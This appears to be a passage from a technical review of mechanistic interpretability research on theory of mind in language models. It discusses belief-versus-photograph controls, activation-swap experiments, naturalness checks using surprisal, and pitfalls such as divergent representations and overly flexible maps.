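In the Dartmouth undergraduate thesis *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) used the photograph control on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The matched sets of prompts vary an agent's belief, the state of the physical world and the correct answer. Sahin combined causal mediation, which estimates how much a component contributes to an answer by intervening on it, with a comparison of which prompts produce similar activations.

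Attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation no longer matched the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was a belief or a photograph, even though the photograph prompts involve no agent. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that models might solve false-belief problems by reusing a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, rather than by memorizing familiar stories or using a mechanism specialized for minds.

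Noor's belief can't be only a mismatch signal, because that signal marks the belief as out of date without specifying oat milk. This is easy to overlook in a story with only two milks, where ruling out the current milk leaves just one. The pair in which "oat" and "almond" trade places distinguishes the signal from the belief. Noor is wrong in both stories, so copying a mismatch signal should leave the answer at "oat milk", while copying her belief should change it to "almond milk".

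### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

Steele and colleagues found that models use a small subspace at the end of a question to select between a character's belief and the fact. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han ask whether models use the same kind of selector for other contexts that can differ from reality.

They wrote short texts in which a cup, for example, is blue in reality and green in some other context. The other context was one of nine types: a painting, a dream, a movie, a belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical ("If things were different") or a possibility ("Possibly"). At a later mention of the cup, simple classifiers could recover its color in the other context for all nine types.

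The causal test used five of the context types. The researchers trained a subspace to switch the model's answer from the real color to the other color in one type, then used the same subspace for swaps in the other types. They scored the results with a transfer index, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the transfer scores for asserted and derived beliefs. They decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of one shared mechanism.

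| Model | Success on its own type | Success on other types | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81% to 85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79% to 84% | 0.71 |

Random subspaces succeeded 28% to 38% of the time. The indices range from 0.71 to 0.89 across models, and each summarizes many combinations of types, some of which transferred less well than others. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than other types were from each other. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. This doesn't fit well with Sahin's result, because a painting is the closest of these contexts to a photograph. But a painting can show something that was never true, and Sahin's model was much larger.

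Each text in the transfer test contrasts reality with one other context, such as Anna's belief or a painting. The shared subspace might therefore encode only "not reality", without specifying which context the answer should come from. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two such contexts would have separate selectors. The selectors were separate when one context modified another. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the selector for what Alice used to believe had no effect on answers about what she believes now, and vice versa.

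### Locating units with the brain-imaging contrast

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) adapted the brain-imaging method to 20 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 families. They had GPT-5 write new stories modeled on those of Saxe and Kanwisher. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. One control is about printed bus schedules still in circulation after a departure time has changed.

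The researchers compared activations just before the answer in the mental stories and the controls. They selected the units that differed most, up to 1% of the model, and set them to zero. They repeated this with other sets of stories, including some about economic games and moral intent.

Averaged over all the sets, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale. That was only 0.06 more than the drop from zeroing the same number of units that hardly distinguished the stories, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the selected units. Other researchers had earlier looked for such units with far fewer stories and found no strong evidence of them.

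This test contrasts more than beliefs and photographs. The mental stories include desires as well as false beliefs, the controls include descriptions of people and objects, and the stories don't come in matched pairs. A unit could therefore be selected because it responds to names or to verbs like "wanted". Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a stricter selection, which required a unit to differ in every comparison between a mental set and a control set. About half of the selected units were the same under both methods, and removing the selected units had similar effects.

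Zeroing the units also impaired entity tracking (following the state of objects in a text) about as much as it impaired theory of mind. This fits Sahin's suggestion of general machinery, but it could also mean that readers need to track objects before they can work out anyone's beliefs about them.

### What shared machinery would mean

If a model uses the same machinery for Noor's belief, an old photo and a dream, the story pair may have failed to isolate belief, and the swap may have copied something like "out of date" or "not reality". The model could also be representing beliefs with general machinery, just as a spreadsheet's column of rents represents rents even though the same code adds up rainfall.

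Researchers have the same disagreement about people. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, notes that children's similar scores on belief and photograph tests could mean that they develop a general understanding of representations. The clearest evidence against this came from autistic children, who often did well on photograph tests but failed false-belief tests.

Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, found the opposite pattern with more closely matched tasks. A woman either looked into two boxes or photographed what was inside, and a man then switched the boxes. The patient had to find a hidden object using either the box she marked or the photo. Four patients passed both the belief task and the photograph task, and seven failed both. Apperly and colleagues note that belief reasoning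 could depend on one process that also handles photographs and another that doesn't, which would fit both the patient results and the brain scans. A model could also have both kinds of process, so finding heads shared between the tasks doesn't rule out others that matter only for beliefs.

To tell whether general machinery represents Noor's belief, it helps to put Noor and a photo in the same story and make them disagree:

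> At eight, the milk is on the shelf, and a camera photographs the kitchen. At nine, a coworker moves the milk to the table. At ten, Noor looks into the kitchen and leaves. At eleven, the coworker moves the milk to the counter.

In the source story, the coworker moves the milk to the windowsill at nine instead of to the table. Researchers take activations from the end of the question about Noor in that story and copy them into each of three questions about the base story. These are the expected answers, worked out by hand:

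| What the copied activations hold | According to Noor | According to the photo | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | table | shelf | counter |
| A mark for "not reality" | table | shelf | table or shelf |
| An instruction to answer from Noor's view | table | table | table |
| A place, with no mark of whose it is | windowsill | windowsill | windowsill |
| A belief that belongs to Noor | windowsill | shelf | counter |

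If the pair failed to isolate belief, we should see the pattern for "not reality" or for an unmarked place. If the model represents Noor's belief, some swap should give the last row, even if the same subspace also carries what photos show in other stories. An instruction to answer from Noor's view would fall between these two cases, because it distinguishes her from the photo but doesn't contain what she believes. There is some evidence that models connect contents to particular people. In the CausalToM experiments by Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to find the right drink partly by matching a label for the character.

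Noor's belief should also affect what she does, which needs a separate test. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting objects by color. Intervening on one subspace always changed the color the model reported but never changed the result of applying the rule. In Falcon3-3B, the intervention changed the result about half the time. So a subspace that controls the answer to "According to Noor" may not be the one the model uses to predict where she goes.

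If Noor wants the milk, changing her belief about its location to "windowsill" should make her go there. Changing what the photo shows should not change where she goes, unless she looked at the photo in the story.

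## Whether edited stories stay natural input

A pair with balanced wording and a matched photo story can still fail in two other ways. The edited story may be one that nobody would write, so that the model responds to the oddity rather than to Noor's belief. Or both stories may be ordinary, but copying activations from one to the other gives the later layers a combination that no text would produce. Passing a check for one problem doesn't rule out the other.

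### A flood with no cause

Prakash and colleagues cite a story from BigToM about a flood. If an edit keeps the gate closed and changes nothing else, the flood has no cause.

A reader will try to make sense of the story, perhaps by assuming that the gate burst or that it rained upstream. Each explanation implies something different about what the characters saw and now believe, so the causal model no longer gives a single answer to compare with the language model's. If the swap fails, the language model may have no representation of the belief, or it may have interpreted the story in a way the researchers didn't expect.

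Whether an edited story stays natural depends mostly on how much of the later text relies on the edited sentence. Changing whether Noor sees the milk swap is safe because that sentence comes last. Changing the customer's order could make the story unnatural, because Noor then fills the pitcher based on that order.

### Surprise, word by word

The cheapest check uses the model's own predictions. The surprise of a token, in bits, is

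$$s_t = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token $w_t$ after reading everything before it. Suppose that after an order for oat milk the model gives "oat" a probability of 50% when Noor fills the pitcher, and after an order for almond milk it gives "oat" 1%. (These numbers are made up.) The surprise rises from 1 bit to 6.6 bits, at a word that is identical in both stories.

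The edited word will often be surprising, which is harmless if the rest of the story follows from it. The later words that both stories share are more useful to check, because a jump in surprise there suggests that they no longer fit the edited story. This check needs one run per story and no human labor.

The probability a language model assigns to a story can mislead in both directions as a test of whether the story is natural. A rare word lowers the probability of a coherent story, and a weak model may not assign a low probability to a flood behind a closed gate, because it doesn't connect the two. That model might still process the text as ordinary input, but the predicted answer would be just as doubtful.

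Human readers can catch these cases, but this takes more work. The people who rated BigToM judged single items, so researchers would need new ratings of both stories in each pair. They would also need several raters. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019), two people scored each rewritten story on a three-point scale, and their agreement was only moderate (0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

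### Rewriting the rest

People can also repair a story by hand when an edit makes it incoherent. Qin and colleagues collected 29,849 such repairs to five-sentence stories. One worker replaced the second sentence with a contrary one, and another changed the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. In one story, Pierre dresses as a vampire for Halloween and gets a black cape. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, a brown sweater makes more sense.

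The workers earned $0.24 for each new sentence and $0.36 for each new ending. At those rates, 160 story pairs would cost $96, so money isn't the main obstacle.

Every repair adds another difference between the two versions. In another story, Alec buys his daughter blocks with letters on them. In the edited version he can't afford any, so in the rewritten ending he makes the blocks himself. This version is coherent, but the two now differ in both what Alec could afford and what he did, and a swap could carry over either difference.

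Counting changed words doesn't show whether a repair has worked. Qin and colleagues compared human ratings with BLEU, a measure of word overlap between a new ending and reference endings. BLEU correlated well with ratings of how closely the ending kept to the original plot (0.68), but slightly negatively with ratings of whether it respected the changed sentence (−0.18). An ending that ignores the change can score highly by staying close to the original. Choosing the repair with the fewest edits from ten that a model wrote may therefore favor endings that ignore the change.

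The GPT-2 models of 2019 often failed in this way. One turned a story about a soccer player who trips over an opponent into one about a guitarist who trips over the guitar. Current models write much better endings, but somebody still has to check that the ending fits.

I expect a shared ending to work better than a repaired one in most cases. The editor can replace the flood in both versions with something that fits an open or a closed gate, such as people meeting by the river that evening, instead of explaining the flood in one version. The story loses some plot, but the later text stays identical.

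### Easy stories and famous ones

Dropping the stories that Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets wrong removes very little of CausalToM. With a weaker model, the same rule keeps only the easy stories, including those where a shortcut gives the right answer. The rule also doesn't remove incoherent stories, because a model can answer a question about a character's belief correctly even if another part of the plot makes no sense. Researchers should report how many pairs they dropped and compare the surprisal of the dropped and kept stories.

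Famous stories have the opposite problem of being too familiar. The Sally test appears in textbooks and papers, usually with the answer, so a model may recall the answer instead of working it out. If a famous story is edited, the model may still respond to the version it remembers, as Claude seemed to when it called the story about Adu's flower a classic false-belief task. Surprise is useful here too, because a model that predicts nearly every word of a story has probably seen it before. In that case, the same plot with new names and objects would make a better test.

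### From CausalToM to BigToM

CausalToM avoids most of these problems by having almost no plot, which raises the question of whether its results hold for richer stories. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their swaps on BigToM with Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Copied activations | Layers where the swap worked in CausalToM | Layers where it worked in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, as a pointer to the answer | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
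| Final token, as the answer itself | after 56 | after 59 |
| The sentence about who sees what | 10 to 23 | up to 17 |
| The question | after 31 | after 26 |
| That sentence and the question | from 10 on | all |

The first two rows pair completely different stories. The right answer was "almond milk" in the base story and "thrilling plot" in the source story. Copying the final token's vector at layers 33 to 51 produced "oat milk", the other milk in the base story, and copying it after layer 59 produced "thrilling plot".

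"Oat milk" is good evidence, like "beer" in CausalToM, because it is not the answer to either story, though there are again only two options. The similar layers are weaker evidence because Llama may look up a word from earlier in the text at about the same depth whatever the question is about.

One of the BigToM swaps also started from an input nobody would normally write, a story followed by a question about a character from a different story. The model answered "unknown" until the researchers copied in the vector for that character's name from the other story, which worked at layers 9 to 28.

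The subspace directions that held the pointer in BigToM differed significantly from those in CausalToM, and Prakash and colleagues leave the reason open. They call the BigToM results preliminary, partly because they couldn't repeat every experiment there.

Part of the difference may come from the method, because the mask selects from directions computed from 500 sample activations, and samples from different datasets would give different directions. A more informative test would use the CausalToM subspace for swaps in BigToM and count how often the predicted answer appears. Until someone runs that test, the layers found with simple stories are a reasonable place to start looking in richer ones, but researchers should train the subspace again, because a subspace from CausalToM is not a general detector of what characters believe.

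### Quiz questions and plain continuation

The text around the story also affects how natural the input is. CausalToM's prompt starts with six numbered rules, followed by the story, a question and the word "Answer:". Instruction-tuned models have seen many prompts like this, but such a document is unusual for a pretrained-only model.

Prakash and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 10 sets of 100 samples:

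| Model | Story doesn't mention who sees whom | Story states who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 28.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained only | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 44.6% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

The smaller Qwen model scored 6.1%, while random choice between two drinks and "unknown" would be right about a third of the time. This suggests that the format itself is causing trouble, so the results may not show that instruction tuning teaches Qwen2.5-14B to track who sees whom.

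Steele and colleagues avoided the quiz format for pretrained-only models by having them complete a plain sentence after a few worked examples. This worked well for telling beliefs from facts, but beliefs about beliefs were harder. Without examples, the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the tuned version 94%. Ordinary examples raised the pretrained-only model's accuracy only to 11%, but a prompt that led it through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, raised it to 99%. The model could therefore do the task when the prompt laid out the steps.

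The rules in CausalToM come before the story, so they can change the model's activations on the story. A successful swap therefore shows how the model handles beliefs when told to track them, which might differ from how it handles them in an ordinary story. Repeating the swap without the rules would test this.

If the rules are removed, the stories must change too, because nobody would complete "Carla believes the bottle contains" with "unknown". Stories about false beliefs work better, since the right answer is always something the text mentions. Whatever the format, both stories in a pair need the same rules and worked examples.

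### Noise or a second text

Natural text makes natural activations more likely but does not guarantee them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of disrupting a prompt before restoring some of its activations. One adds random noise to the vectors of a key word, and the other replaces the word with a similar one.

One experiment used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on ordinary prompts these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" split the attention between the names, 26% to 21%. The noise removed the information about who was giving the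 book, but it also disrupted how the heads normally work.

This affected the conclusions. Restoring the activations of an earlier group of heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a word was replaced, but only about half of it after noise was added. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever possible. They tested models with at most 6 billion parameters and describe their evidence on noise as tentative.

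### Mixing two ordinary vectors

Values copied from a source story are ordinary in the source run, but they may not be ordinary alongside the values already in the base run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with simple geometry. Suppose the vectors a model normally produces all lie within a circle of radius 1. The base vector is (0, 1) and the source vector is (1, 0), both on the edge. Copying the first number from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. Any shape except a box lined up with the axes has some pair of vectors with this problem.

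They also found such shifts in practice with three common methods, including a version of the search that learns subspaces from examples. A shift is harmless for many purposes if the direction in which the vector moved doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use.

A toy network from the same paper shows how a harmful shift can look like a success. The network sorts vectors of four numbers into classes A and B:

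- Ordinary A vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Ordinary B vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and turns on only if the result is above zero. For the four ordinary vectors the results are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it never turns on. To change B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's result is now 0.5, so it turns on and makes the network answer "A", while the units that normally produce "A" stay off. The researcher gets the predicted answer, but through a unit the network never uses without the edit.

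A shift can also do damage that shows up only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same change gives "A" in one context and an unrelated class C in another. This gives Noor a reason to ask several questions after each swap, including some whose answers should stay the same.

Grant and colleagues reduce the shifts by changing how the subspace is trained. They average the vectors from ordinary inputs that already have the intended combination of values, and penalize swapped vectors for being far from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shifts without lowering the IIA. They caution that smaller shifts make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

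This remedy needs ordinary stories with the right combination of belief and desire, which researchers can plan for when they write the pairs. In the pair with "oat" and "almond" exchanged, copying only Noor's belief should leave her wanting oat milk and believing the pitcher holds almond milk. The story in which she sees the swap has the same combination but differs in what she saw, so a version where she misses the swap and her coworker tells her later would be a closer match.

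### How far is too far

Software can flag swapped vectors that look unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far a vector $a$ lies from those of ordinary runs:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average ordinary vector and $\Sigma$ describes how ordinary vectors vary. By default, the library flags any vector with $D$ above 2, which seems too strict for long vectors because $D$ grows with the number of dimensions. If ordinary vectors follow a bell curve in every direction, a typical one has a $D$ of about 2.8 in 8 dimensions and about 90 in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3-70B. It is safer to set the threshold from ordinary stories that weren't used to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

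The library calls a flagged vector "pernicious" if the swap had a sizable effect on the output. This test doesn't work for belief swaps, because a successful swap is supposed to change the answer.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler comparison. After interventions on Gemma 3, the changed vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were within about 10% of the original lengths. But vectors from different ordinary runs mostly had similarities of at least 0.997, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a changed vector is normal.

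Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect of swapping one component includes interactions with the rest of the network, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and swapped activations. This is another reason to keep the two stories close together and to check the results of the wider CausalToM pairs against a minimal pair.

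None of these distances directly shows whether a swap used a hidden route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by building a test with known harmful interventions and scoring detectors against it.

### Maps that fit anything

A successful swap can also mislead when the method for finding the variable is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A perfect IIA obtained with such unrestricted maps therefore reveals nothing about the network.

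They demonstrated this on sentences about two people, like the one about John and Mary. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. Even a random network's activations preserve the text in scrambled form, so the map can unscramble it, work out the answer itself, and produce a vector that leads to the predicted answer. A linear map came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

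Sutter and colleagues note that their proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But they measured the 100% result on held-out examples, so testing the map on new stories of the same kind isn't a sufficient check. Running the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights is a better control. If the search finds Noor's belief there too, the result comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

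### Removing the subspace from an ordinary run

To address this problem, Steele and colleagues use only linear maps and compare every result with random subspaces. They also remove the subspace from ordinary runs, where nothing has been copied into it, to test whether the model relies on it. If a swap works only through a route the model doesn't normally use, this removal should make no difference.

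Removing the subspaces that select between a character's belief and the fact lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 95.6% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to 0% on belief and from 77% to 2% on facts. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the selector for the other kind of question, had little effect. The errors were more specific than general confusion, because the answers shifted toward the other color in the text. When asked about a character's belief, for example, the model named the real color.

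This is strong evidence that the models use these subspaces in ordinary runs, especially for OLMo 2, which was nearly always right before the removal. But removing a subspace is itself unnatural and could create activations the model never normally produces. Replacing the activations in the subspace with their average would be a gentler test.

Steele and colleagues' failed control shows that their swaps had this kind of problem. Copying the belief selector into a question that was already about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. They traced this to source texts whose activations were slightly outside the usual range for such questions. The control was uninformative in Mistral, because the answer stayed the same 66.7% of the time with the selector and 63.3% of the time with a random subspace.

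The pair with the musician is the same kind of control for stories, because copying Noor's belief there should also leave the answer unchanged. If the answer does change, the successful swaps from the same subspace need rechecking.
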